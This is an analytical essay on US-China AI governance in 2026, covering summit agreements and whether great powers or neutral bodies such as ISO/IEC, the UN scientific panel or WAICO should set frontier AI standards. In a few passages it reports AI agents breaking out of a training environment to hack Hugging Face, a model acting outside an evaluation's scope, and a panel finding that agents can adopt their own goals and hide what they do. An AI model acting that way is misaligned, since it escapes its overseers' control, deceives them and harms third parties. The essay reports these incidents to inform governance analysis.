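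A few days later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But by late October, officials on both sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the next summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific-rim economies. Trump said there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's account of the meeting describes no specific mechanism that the two leaders agreed on.

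The same day, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. At the White House on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to develop joint guardrails, just the two of them, according to *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026), from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. Bessent added that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military decision.

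| | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington, September** | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side must disclose |
| **Shenzhen, November** | To work out joint guardrails and, according to Bessent, to keep humans involved in major military decisions | What the guardrails are, which models they cover, when they start and who checks |

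The "minimum guardrails" are best understood as an agreement to write rules. They contain no compute threshold, reporting format or test, so no company has yet had to change anything because of them.

The promise about military decisions is more specific. Like the refusal to use gas in the Second World War, "a human decides" is a simple line that both sides can recognise. It also extends Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it covers how armies use AI, not how companies build it, and the leaders would still have to decide what makes a military action "major".

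Trump's statements in November can be reconciled. He rejected rules that a global body might impose on American companies, but accepted the idea of rules that he and Xi would write. This resembles the club in Drezner's table, where the largest powers settle a standard and other states receive it once it is finished. But the members of such a club must first agree. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so highly for global competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult.

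### What strong states do well

Two governments can usually agree faster than a hundred can. The Chinese and American governments announced their incident channel five days after Bessent made the proposal public, though they had not yet decided how it would work. In the Basel case, Britain and the United States agreed on a definition after a larger committee had failed to. Speed is especially valuable for AI because tests and thresholds can go out of date before a long negotiation ends.

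Powerful states also have much of the relevant expertise. American and Chinese companies make the most powerful models, and their governments can ask them how the models work. These governments also have secret intelligence about cyberattacks and biological weapons, which they would hesitate to share with an international committee. An American test for weapons risks may be better than one that inexperienced negotiators assemble from many countries' proposals.

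The strongest argument for letting powerful states set the standard is that they can enforce it. A government can fine companies in its jurisdiction, inspect their data centres or refuse them licences. If Washington and Beijing each applied an agreed standard at home, they would cover most frontier developers without needing a new international inspectorate. But each would still want proof that the other was doing so, and a powerful state that cheats is much harder to punish than a small one.

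### Where the approach breaks down

A government that writes a standard tends to write one that its own companies can meet, though not necessarily in order to favor them. American officials who know American models best will naturally design tests around how those models work. Those tests may classify a Chinese model with published weights as dangerous because users can remove its refusals, while accepting a similar American model that runs only on its developer's computers. Such a rule may be justified on safety grounds, but the Chinese government would want someone other than the Americans to confirm that.

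Other states can also refuse. France resisted the Greenwich meridian for 27 years, which did little harm to anyone else. If China rejected an American testing standard for even two years, its companies could release several generations of models without the test, and American companies would press their own government to relax the standard. Pressure works better on states that depend on the stronger state's market. China sells AI mainly at home and already does without the best American chips, so closing the American market to its models would give it only a modest reason to comply.

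Drezner's rival standards are then the likely result, at least for a while. A company in a third country might have to pass an American audit, a European documentation check and a Chinese content test, even though none of the three governments had gained the cooperation of the other two. Compliance would be expensive, and the most dangerous developers would answer to whichever government had the weakest requirements.

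A strong state's policy can also change with its leaders. The United States dropped its 2023 executive order and its January 2025 chip rule after the administration changed, and the White House accord rests on voluntary promises that the next president may not press anyone to keep. Trump went from wanting no change in September to promising joint guardrails in November. Domestic politics may push him further in either direction, since his party has just suffered losses in the midterm elections, as Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

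A foreign government deciding whether to build its own rules around an American standard has to consider that the United States might reverse it. Moving first gives a state an advantage only if others believe it will keep its standard. Congress could make a standard harder to reverse by writing it into law, and the Senate could do so by approving a treaty with a two-thirds vote, but both would take much longer than a president's signature alone.

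## Why distrust of powerful states may favour an international body

Even a government that expected the United States to follow its own standard might wonder why Washington had proposed it. Suppose state A, which leads in AI, proposes to state B that every developer report its training methods and test results to inspectors from both countries three months before releasing a model. A might want those reports because it is worried about dangerous models, or because it hopes to read its rivals' secrets and delay their products. B cannot tell which from the text of the proposal, and A's assurances don't help because A would give them in either case.

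Such a proposal could be a response to recent events, with no hidden motive. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, later acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation. But a leader can sincerely worry about such incidents and still see a chance to hold its rival back.

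### What an outsider's approval is worth

An outside body may be able to judge the proposal better than B can. How much its approval should reassure B depends on both how often it approves good proposals and how often it approves bad ones. The illustrative numbers below compare a neutral body with a captured one, which the proposing state largely controls. Each body considers 100 fair proposals and 100 self-serving ones.

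| | Neutral body | Captured body |
|---|---|---|
| Fair proposals it approves | 80 | 80 |
| Self-serving proposals it approves | 20 | 70 |
| Chance that an approved proposal is fair | 80% | 53% |
| Chance that a rejected proposal is fair | 20% | 40% |

Before either body votes, B thinks a proposal has a 50% chance of being fair. The neutral body approves 100 proposals, 80 of them fair, so its approval raises that chance to 80%. The captured body approves 150, also including 80 fair ones, so its approval raises the chance to only about 53%. Both bodies approve fair proposals at the same rate, so the neutral body's approval is stronger evidence of fairness only because that body rejects most self-serving proposals.

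This can change B's decision. Suppose B gains 2 by joining a fair agreement and loses 3 by joining a self-serving one. B should join only if the chance that the agreement is fair is above 60%. It would therefore accept the proposal if the neutral body had approved it, but refuse it if the captured body had approved it or if nobody had vetted it.

Approval may still not be enough if B is very suspicious. If B starts out believing that only 20% of A's proposals are fair, the neutral body's approval raises that to 50%, and B still refuses. The neutral body also blocks 20 of every 100 fair proposals, which is a loss if those rules would have prevented accidents. Nobody has measured approval rates like these for a real body. Governments would have to estimate them from the body's record, and a new AI body would not have one.

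### Why a strong state might accept the constraint

A powerful state gives up some control when it asks an international organisation for approval, so it needs a reason to ask. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, attribute the appeal of such organisations to centralisation and independence. Centralisation means a permanent staff and a fixed place to do business. Independence lets an organisation do things that states would resent if another state did them. For example, a former colony may prefer a loan from an international bank to one from its old ruler, even on the same terms. A strong state can still influence the organisation, but interfering too openly destroys the independence that made the organisation useful.

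In *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), the political scientist Alexander Thompson applies this idea to military force. He argues that a strong state sends information to two audiences when it goes through an international organisation. Foreign leaders learn about its intentions, because it has accepted limits that a more aggressive state would refuse. Foreign publics, who know little about the policy, learn that governments with different interests have judged it acceptable.

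Thompson lists four drawbacks for a state of going through an organisation: fewer options, bargaining with other members, lost time, and closer scrutiny afterwards. A state's willingness to accept these drawbacks is evidence of its motives if they weigh more heavily on a state with bad motives. Suppose two leaders each value an AI rule shared only with their allies at 4, and one that an international body applies worldwide at 10. For a leader who wants safety, the drawbacks of going through the body reduce the 10 by 3, mostly because of delay and compromise. For a leader who wants rivals' secrets, they reduce it by 8, because the body's staff would read the reports instead. The first leader prefers the body (7 against 4) and the second prefers the allies (4 against 2). Other states can therefore learn something about a leader's motives from this choice before the body votes.

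Accepting some of the four drawbacks would reveal less about a government's sincerity in AI negotiations. A government that wants to invade a country loses something by waiting, but one that proposes an AI rule just to look responsible can wait indefinitely. Whether a government lets someone else control the reports is a better test of its sincerity.

The body's membership also matters. Thompson draws on research on the US Congress, which suggests that a committee's advice is most informative when its members have diverse views and its middle member is close to the middle of the whole chamber. The UN Security Council has fifteen members from different regions, and approving a use of force requires nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. A coalition of allies' approval provides much less information than the Council's, because allies would probably have agreed anyway.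 Similarly, the G7's approval of an American AI rule would do little to reassure China, since the other six members are American allies.

Thompson's main evidence is the Gulf War. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States sought the Security Council's support at every stage, and it attacked only after the Council had passed twelve resolutions. The United States did not need military help, since most of the troops and equipment were American and the coalition was a burden on the battlefield. President George H. W. Bush and his advisers said they wanted the political benefits. Almost forty countries sent personnel, and Japan contributed about $10 billion. The Council did not endorse the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the United States then struggled to find partners for peacekeeping and reconstruction. In a survey that January, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe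 the UN over the American government if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of approval. In 1990 Iraq had openly invaded its neighbour, so many governments might have supported the war without a vote.

Thompson's argument is about reassuring bystanders. In these wars, the Security Council's approval did not need to persuade Iraq, but an American proposal on frontier AI would have to persuade China, the state whose behaviour it was most likely meant to change. The argument therefore applies better to countries such as Brazil or Indonesia, which must decide whether to adopt a rule that a great power has written.

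### Approval as a focal point

The political scientist Erik Voeten argued in 2005 that the Security Council's approval matters because governments use it as a focal point to coordinate their response to a superpower. They expect each other to go along with a war the Council has authorised, and to punish a superpower politically if it goes ahead without authorisation. Voeten did not think the approval worked as an expert judgement, because the Council's members are diplomats who vote in their governments' interests and often trade favours, rather than weighing evidence as a court would.

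Suppose ten medium-sized states dislike a rule that A has proposed. If at least six refuse it, A will have to change it, but if fewer do, those that refuse will lose access to A's chips. Each state will therefore refuse only if it expects at least five others to do the same. A public vote against the rule can give all ten that expectation, even if they learn nothing new about the rule from it.

The two theories suggest different bodies for AI. If approval works by providing information, governments should want a panel of good scientists with access to the models. If it works as a focal point, they need a body they all watch, even if its members know little about AI. A panel of scientists could judge a proposal correctly without any government expecting the others to follow its advice.

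Both effects may contribute, since an announcer chosen on merit influenced players in McAdams and Nadler's experiment more than a random device did. Thompson also suggests that governments coordinate around the Security Council partly because its diverse membership makes its approval informative.

### When a biased mediator is more believable

Neutrality can also make an outsider less believable. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, considers a mediator who warns one side that the other will fight or walk away unless it gets a concession. A neutral mediator who only wants a deal has a reason to give this warning even if it is false.

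In another example, states A and B must split a $100 million bill for inspecting data centres. A would pay up to $70 million to get the agreement, and thinks B's limit is equally likely to be $70 million or $40 million. If A asks B for $40 million, B will agree, and A will pay $60 million, which is $10 million below its limit. If A asks for $70 million, there is an even chance that B agrees and A pays $30 million, which is $40 million below its limit. Otherwise there is no deal. Asking for $70 million therefore gains A $20 million on average, compared with $10 million for the safer request, so A asks for $70 million and the talks fail half the time.

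Now suppose a mediator learns B's limit from a source that is right 90% of the time. If A believed the mediator, it would ask for $70 million only when B could probably pay it, and the talks would fail 5% of the time. But a mediator who cares only about reaching a deal will always say B's limit is $40 million, because a request for that amount can't fail. A knows this, so it ignores the advice.

A would do better to listen to an ally. Suppose the ally cares half as much about A's savings as A does, and counts failed talks as a $20 million loss. The table shows what each piece of advice is worth to the ally, in millions of dollars, if A follows it.

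| What the ally has found out | Advises asking for $70m | Advises asking for $40m |
|---|---|---|
| B would probably pay $70m | 16 | 5 |
| B would probably pay only $40m | −16 | 5 |

The ally does best by telling the truth in both cases, so A can believe the ally when it recommends the concession. But an ally that cared far more about A's savings than A did might urge A to take foolish risks.

Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had an envoy warn Argentina's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig was right, but he sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give the same warning even if Britain had not intended to fight. In 1999 a Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade while Russian officials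 were warning Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. Russia was friendly to Serbia, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms.

These cases do not test neutral mediators, because neither Haig nor Chernomyrdin was neutral. Some scholars also doubt that the threat of invasion persuaded Milošević. Kydd cites a study by Patrick Regan in which conflicts lasted longer when outsiders intervened neutrally than when they took sides. That fits the theory, but outsiders may be more likely to stay neutral in conflicts that are already hard to end.

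### Which kind of outsider to trust

Kydd and Thompson answer different questions. Kydd's mediator tells a state what its opponent will accept, and the state is more likely to believe a friend about this than someone who wants a deal whatever the terms. For example, the American government might believe Britain's warning that China would never accept a certain inspection rule, but discount the same warning from a UN official whose job was to get a treaty signed.

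Thompson's organisation tells states whether a proposal serves more than the interests of the state proposing it. An ally of that state would be a poor judge of this. A body that wanted an agreement regardless of its terms would also be a poor judge, because it would approve every proposal, fair or not, and leave the odds at 50%. The body must therefore be both independent of the great powers and willing to reject a treaty that would have made its reputation.

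Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that in a single round of talks, a mediator can build trust between two sides if it cares about the issue, holds a moderate position and would not lose too much from conflict. A mediator that is strongly biased or only wants cooperation fails. A mediator that wants to keep a reputation for honesty can build trust despite limited bias or indifference. A permanent body has more reason to protect its reputation than an envoy sent for one negotiation.

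An outsider also needs independent information to help, whatever its sympathies. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, show that a mediator who only passes on information from the two sides cannot improve the outcome, because each side has the same reason to bluff to the mediator as to its opponent. They reanalysed 688 disputes between states and found no significant effect from mediators of this kind. Their example of a mediator with independent information is the American envoy Robert Gates, who used US intelligence and war games in 1990 to show India and Pakistan that neither would gain from a war.

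A body that only collected reports from governments would therefore do little to reduce suspicion between them. A body with its own testers could run A's proposed evaluation on models from both countries. It might find that the test delays B's companies by four months and A's by two weeks, without asking either government how much delay it could bear.

### How Washington and Beijing read each other

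The American and Chinese governments have both voiced their suspicions publicly. In July 2025 the Trump administration complained in its AI Action Plan that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. A few days later the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

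The accusations continued in 2026, when China responded to American complaints about the copying of models by accusing the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

It is important to separate what people have said about their own aims from what their rivals say about them.

| Proposal | Aims its supporters state | Motive its critics see |
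|---|---|---|
| China's plans for AI governance through the UN | Inclusive AI that helps poorer countries develop | Diplomatic influence and easier exports |
| Dario Amodei's call to slow frontier AI | Safety, and slowing China's progress | Containing China |

In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, the American analysts Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that the spread of China's approach would help Chinese companies sell their models abroad and raise costs for American companies. That effect is plausible, but it doesn't prove that China made the proposals for this reason. They also advise Washington to join international talks on AI to make sure that American interests are represented. A Chinese reader could easily take this advice as evidence that the United States would use a neutral forum just as the analysts accuse China of using it.

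In the second case, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay in September 2026 that called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. According to ABC News, he also wrote that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on chip sales, and that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", while the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei does not speak for the American government, but he had stated both motives openly, so Chinese readers did not have to guess that he wanted to slow China's progress.

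Trump has also openly treated AI as a contest, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a post that the German Marshall Fund quotes. If he later proposed a limit on frontier models, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect it was meant to help the United States win.

Some people in both countries are less suspicious. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September 2026 that the need for cooperation on AI was growing. The two governments also agreed that month to set up their channel for AI incidents, although sharing news of an accident requires much less trust than letting a rival inspect a model.

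### What other states want

Governments outside both camps have different worries. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for collective global efforts on governance and standards, and said governance should also ensure access to AI for all, especially in the developing world. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI; only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The vote suggests that many governments want advice that does not come from Washington or Beijing alone. It is weak evidence that they would let such a panel decide anything, since they gave up almost nothing by supporting it.

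These states may also benefit from the rivalry. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes Southeast Asia as a growing focus of both powers' efforts to build AI partnerships. A government that both powers want as a partner can ask each for better chips, cheaper models or training for its engineers. It might be reluctant to give up that position for a single international standard, even a neutral one.

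### What neutrality cannot fix

A neutral body is hardest to create among the states that most need one. *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* presents a model in which states delegate decisions to an international organisation only if their interests are already fairly close and they are not too uncertain about each other's preferences. States also misrepresent their preferences to move the common policy closer to what they want. The United States and China are far from meeting those two conditions, and Kratsios's speech suggests that Washington currently distrusts international bodies as well as China.

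Approval also can't persuade a state that prefers no agreement to a fair test. That state would need a less burdensome test or something in return, such as access to chips.

Protecting secrets is the hardest problem. Governments will share some sensitive information with an international body if they trust its staff to keep it confidential, and a company might prefer to show its training methods to such a body than to a foreign government. But no government is likely to let any outsider examine the models its armed forces or intelligence agencies use. A leaked copy of a model does the same damage whatever the nationality of the inspector who leaked it. A neutral body may also have spies among its staff. In the 1990s, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

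The two powers could exempt their military models from inspection and apply the agreement only to commercial ones. Each would then have to wonder whether its rival was moving its most dangerous work into the exempt category, and a neutral inspector could not tell them without access to the military models.

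## How neutral international bodies are, and how the work could be divided

The people who write a draft can settle most of its content before anyone votes, so giving every country one vote does not make an international body neutral. ISO and IEC are good examples, and Büthe and Mattli estimate in *Standards for global markets* that the two account for about 80% of all international product standards.

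### From proposal to vote

Suppose State A wants ISO and IEC to adopt its rule for counting training compute. Its national standards body sends a proposal to the two organizations' joint AI committee. The committee's members vote on whether to take it up, and at least five of them must promise to send experts.

A working group of experts then writes a draft. They would decide, for example, whether training after the first stage counts towards the total. The national bodies comment on the draft until they reach consensus, which ISO and IEC define as the absence of sustained opposition. Objections need a technical reason, so the committee can overrule a delegate who says only that the rule would hurt State B's companies.

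Next, every national member of ISO and IEC can vote on the draft and suggest changes. If they ask for technical changes, the revised draft goes to a final vote, in which they can only accept or reject it. In both votes, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and votes against a draft without a technical reason don't count.

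The AI committee has 45 participating members and 25 observers, according to Roberts and Ziosi. If 40 participating members and ten other countries voted, a draft would need at least 27 votes from the 40 and no more than 12 votes against it from all 50. The United States and China have one vote each, so they could not block a draft by themselves, but 13 European countries voting together could.

Neither great power formally controls the committee. But each stage settles more detail, and the committee does not reopen an earlier stage unless members reject the draft outright. If State B first read the compute rule at the vote, it would be too late to change much.

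Taking part from the beginning requires a lot of money and time. Most experts come from industry, and their employers pay for their travel and time. If an expert attended four meetings a year for three years, at $5,000 per meeting, the trips alone would cost $60,000. One person told Roberts and Ziosi that some experts working for large technology companies spend 80 hours a week on standards, while those from civil society struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process.

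Poorer countries send smaller delegations and often abstain. Some large companies place experts on several national committees, which lets them influence more than one country's vote. A committee can therefore be fairly neutral between states and still favour companies that can afford to attend.

### Who gets their way

Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers in 2001 and 2002 to find out who succeeds under these procedures. The managers worked for American, British, German, Spanish and Swedish companies in five industries: chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel. About 32% of those contacted replied, giving 1,385 responses.

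| | American companies | European companies |
|---|---|---|
| Think standards should be developed mainly at the international level | 52% | 93% |
| Have heard of a new international standard by the time countries can vote on the draft | Under 70% | 83% |
| Ask their national standards body for help at least sometimes | 13% | 38% |
| Ask a government department for help at least sometimes | 9% | 14% |

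Büthe and Mattli trace these differences to how each side organises standards at home. A European country usually has one national standards body, structured much like ISO. It tells companies about upcoming international standards and takes a single national position to the international committee. The United States has several hundred standards organisations, which compete with each other and earn money by selling their standards. They tend to tell only their own members about international drafts, and the country often struggles to present a single position.

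Hearing about a draft late matters because most managers on both sides said early involvement was important to their influence. European companies were also more involved. They were 11.5 percentage points less likely than otherwise identical American companies to take part rarely or never. A company's size made no difference once Büthe and Mattli allowed for other factors, such as how much it exported.

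They conclude that a country's influence depends on how well its own standards system feeds into the international one, not on its economic power. Their later work on accounting rules supports this. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, published in The Regulatory Review, explains that the United States is well organised in finance and tends to prevail there, while Europe tends to prevail in product standards. Overall economic power cannot easily explain why each side wins in a different field.

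But the United States and Europe were about equally powerful, so comparing them reveals little about what happens when one side is much weaker. Büthe and Mattli themselves expect rich countries to play a much larger role than poor ones, which often cannot afford to attend. The survey also relies on managers' accounts of their own experience.

Krasner, by contrast, found that stronger states usually got the communications rules they wanted. Both findings could be right, because Krasner studied governments that could sometimes act without each other's consent, while Büthe and Mattli studied companies that had accepted a committee's authority. A state's power may largely determine whether it accepts a committee's authority, and its organisation may largely determine how well it does once it has accepted.

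If so, the United States has a reason to be wary of ISO and IEC even if their rules are unbiased. China's regulator directs much of the country's standards work, so China may find it easier to arrive early with a single position. The American government can still reject a result it dislikes.

### What happened when food standards became law

States are more likely to fight a committee's decisions when they stand to lose more from them. Two UN agencies run the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which has set international food standards since the 1960s. Governments could largely ignore these standards until January 1995, when the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health took effect.

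*The Globalization of Health and Safety Standards* (Büthe 2008) describes how the agreement gave Codex standards legal weight. If a country's food rule conforms to a Codex standard, the WTO presumes the rule is legal. A country may set a stricter rule, but it needs scientific evidence, and other countries can challenge the rule before a WTO panel. The agreement also covers standards that Codex had not yet written, so governments gave Codex power over rules whose content they could not know.

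Codex voted on growth hormones in beef only six months later, in July 1995. American farmers used these hormones, but the European Community had banned them and had kept out beef from treated cattle since 1989. Codex voted 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, to adopt standards that treated five of the hormones as safe when farmers used them properly.

The United States and Canada then challenged the European ban. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that Europe had not based the ban on a proper assessment of the risks. But they also said that a country does not have to follow Codex standards exactly, and that the challenger must first make a plausible case. The European Union kept the ban anyway. In July 1999 the United States responded with 100% tariffs on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada also imposed tariffs. In 2009 Europe and the United States reached a compromise: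 Europe kept its ban but admitted more American beef from untreated cattle.

This dispute began before the trade rules, as Codex had already rejected the hormone standards in 1991. But the rules gave both sides much more to gain from winning the vote, and both sides began using a technical committee to prepare for a lawsuit. Codex has had other close votes since, including one in 2012 that approved limits for ractopamine, another growth drug, by 69 votes to 67.

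Such a narrow vote also makes a poor focal point. Europe had little reason to think everyone expected it to give way when 33 countries had voted for the standard and 29 against it.

An AI standard could become political in the same way. Experts might agree fairly easily on how to count compute for voluntary reports. But if a treaty used their method to decide which training runs to ban, governments would have a strong reason to choose experts who would defend their national interests.

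### The candidates for AI

Several international bodies already work on AI. The table shows where they stood in December 2026.

| Body | What it can do | Members | Expertise | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC AI committee** | Write voluntary standards | 45 participating countries, including the United States and China | Strong on standards, weaker on frontier AI | 18 to 36 months per standard |
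| **ITU** | Write voluntary telecommunications standards | Nearly every state, plus companies | Mainly telecommunications | Varies, often years |
| **UN scientific panel** | Assess evidence | 40 individual experts | Strong on research, but no testing laboratory | Published its first brief about two months after an incident |
| **UN Global Dialogue** | Host discussions | All UN member states | Relies on the panel and other experts | Meets once a year |
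| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | Coordinate rules and standards | 38 founding members, but not the United States | Not yet clear | Still being set up |
| **Network of AI institutes** | Compare and improve tests | Ten members, but not China | Strong on testing | Three joint exercises by July 2025, and none published since |

**The ISO/IEC committee** comes closest to being neutral between the two powers, but it is slow. A standard begun in December 2026 would probably appear between mid-2028 and the end of 2029. ISO and IEC can put an outside organisation's text through a faster procedure, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that the reduced scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the standard. Efforts to include more people have slowed the work further, because newcomers sometimes reopen nearly settled questions.

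The committee also lacks some people with relevant expertise. Interviewees said OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent. Fort (2024) adds in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that most of the committee's national members are general standards organisations without deep knowledge of AI.

The committee is also poorly placed to settle disagreements about values. One interviewee gave the example of an American test for discrimination, which treats hiring as suspect if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. The interviewee said an AI system that followed this test would be illegal in Britain. Experts who can explain how to calculate the ratio still cannot tell two countries which ratio to accept, and they would face the same difficulty in setting an acceptable risk of catastrophe.

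**ITU** has a wider membership, but Fort notes that its place in the UN system makes its work more political. Critics say its procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and some major American companies have stopped taking part. According to Semafor's *Token diplomacy*, the leaders of American frontier laboratories did not attend ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026.

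**The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has shown that an international body can work quickly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and the panel published an assessment on 21 September. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its conclusions that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and, more seriously, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

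No more than two of the panel's 40 experts may share a nationality or an employer, which makes it hard for any government to dominate the panel. Its criticism of how a leading American company trains its models is some evidence of independence. But the panel has not yet had to judge between American and Chinese claims, and the United States voted against appointing it.

The panel also has no power to set rules. It informs the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss AI, and neither can produce binding law, as Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out. In its early report, the panel says that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

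**The World AI Cooperation Organization**, or WAICO, is China's project. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and others soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not India or any EU country. By November there were 38 founding members, and China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

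Magliveras lists aligning AI rules and technical standards among the functions of WAICO, which covers only civilian AI. Its council will decide by consensus where possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. Two-thirds of the members must be present, so if all 38 founders joined, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of those could pass a decision, even if China opposed it.

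WAICO's formal rules do not give China control, but China proposed the organisation, hosts its headquarters and has by far the strongest AI industry among its members. The agreement also allows donations from governments and companies if the council approves them, so a rich member could gain influence by paying for projects.

Experts disagree about how much WAICO will matter for standards. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues that training officials and setting technical standards at WAICO could gradually make China's approach seem normal. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly repackages China's existing projects with developing countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through the use of Chinese models than through documents.

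China's early promises fit Blablová's view better. They include 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from developing countries (Thome, 2026, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*). Either way, the American government is unlikely to accept WAICO as a judge of American models.

The members of the network of AI institutes know how to test frontier models, but each answers to its own government. Most of those governments are American allies, and China is not a member.

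No existing body has the access, the staff and the trust of both powers needed to write and apply a demanding standard for frontier AI. Several researchers have proposed dividing the work instead.

### Dividing the work by speed or membership

Roberts and Ziosi would divide the work by how quickly each part goes out of date. ISO and IEC would write general procedures that change slowly, while AI institutes and industry groups would supply the technical details. For example, an ISO standard might require a developer to test a model's hacking abilities before release and record the method, while an institute updated the test every few months. ISO and IEC already have formal links with two industry groups, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, but their relations with the institutes appear weak.

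The weakness of this plan is that the test's details can decide who passes, as they did when two honest institutes measured rises of 6 and 25 points for the same model. The institute that updated the test would hold much of the power, and ISO's broad membership would not make that institute neutral.

Fort proposes three groups that could write standards with the institutes' help, and rates each group's strengths.

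| Who writes the standard | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and ten partners that signed a 2024 declaration in Seoul | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with those partners | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The ISO/IEC AI committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

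These ratings are Fort's judgements, but events since 2024 support the one on incident response, which was among the first AI matters on which the United States and China agreed to set up a channel. China also has a clearer counterpart to the institutes than it did in 2024, because several Chinese research organisations formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025.

The three groups could work in parallel, and the first could later submit its standards to ISO and IEC. But then a group without China would set the safety thresholds, which affect the balance between the two powers most directly. Chinese negotiators would receive a nearly finished rule and have good reason to see the ISO vote as a formality.

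Fort's plan also depends on governments giving the institutes more staff and a mandate to write standards. The institutes' network has since moved towards measurement and dropped "safety" from its name, so it is less likely to take a larger role in setting safety thresholds.

### Certifying countries instead of models

In 2023 Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than inspect every company. Each country would license and supervise its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the country's rules and regulators met an international standard.

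Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise airlines, and the United States can stop a country's airlines from adding American routes if it finds that country's supervision inadequate.

Trager and co-authors would use trade to enforce the AI standard. Certified countries would not import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or sell those countries AI chips or other important inputs. A small country that wanted chips and customers would then have a strong reason to supervise its developers properly.

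Certifying countries has three advantages. It keeps the international staff small, it reveals fewer company secrets because most inspections are domestic, and it does not require anyone to declare a particular model safe. As *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes, Britain's AI institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify that a model is safe.

But a good regulator can still miss a dangerous model. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a country with excellent civilian rules could still run a reckless military project.

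The larger problem is that the organisation would struggle to enforce a refusal to certify the United States or China. Other countries could hardly stop buying from both, and each power would probably ignore a refusal it considered unfair. Trade penalties would also raise the stakes of every decision, as they did at Codex. Jurisdictional certification therefore looks better suited to spreading a standard the two powers have already accepted than to making them accept one.

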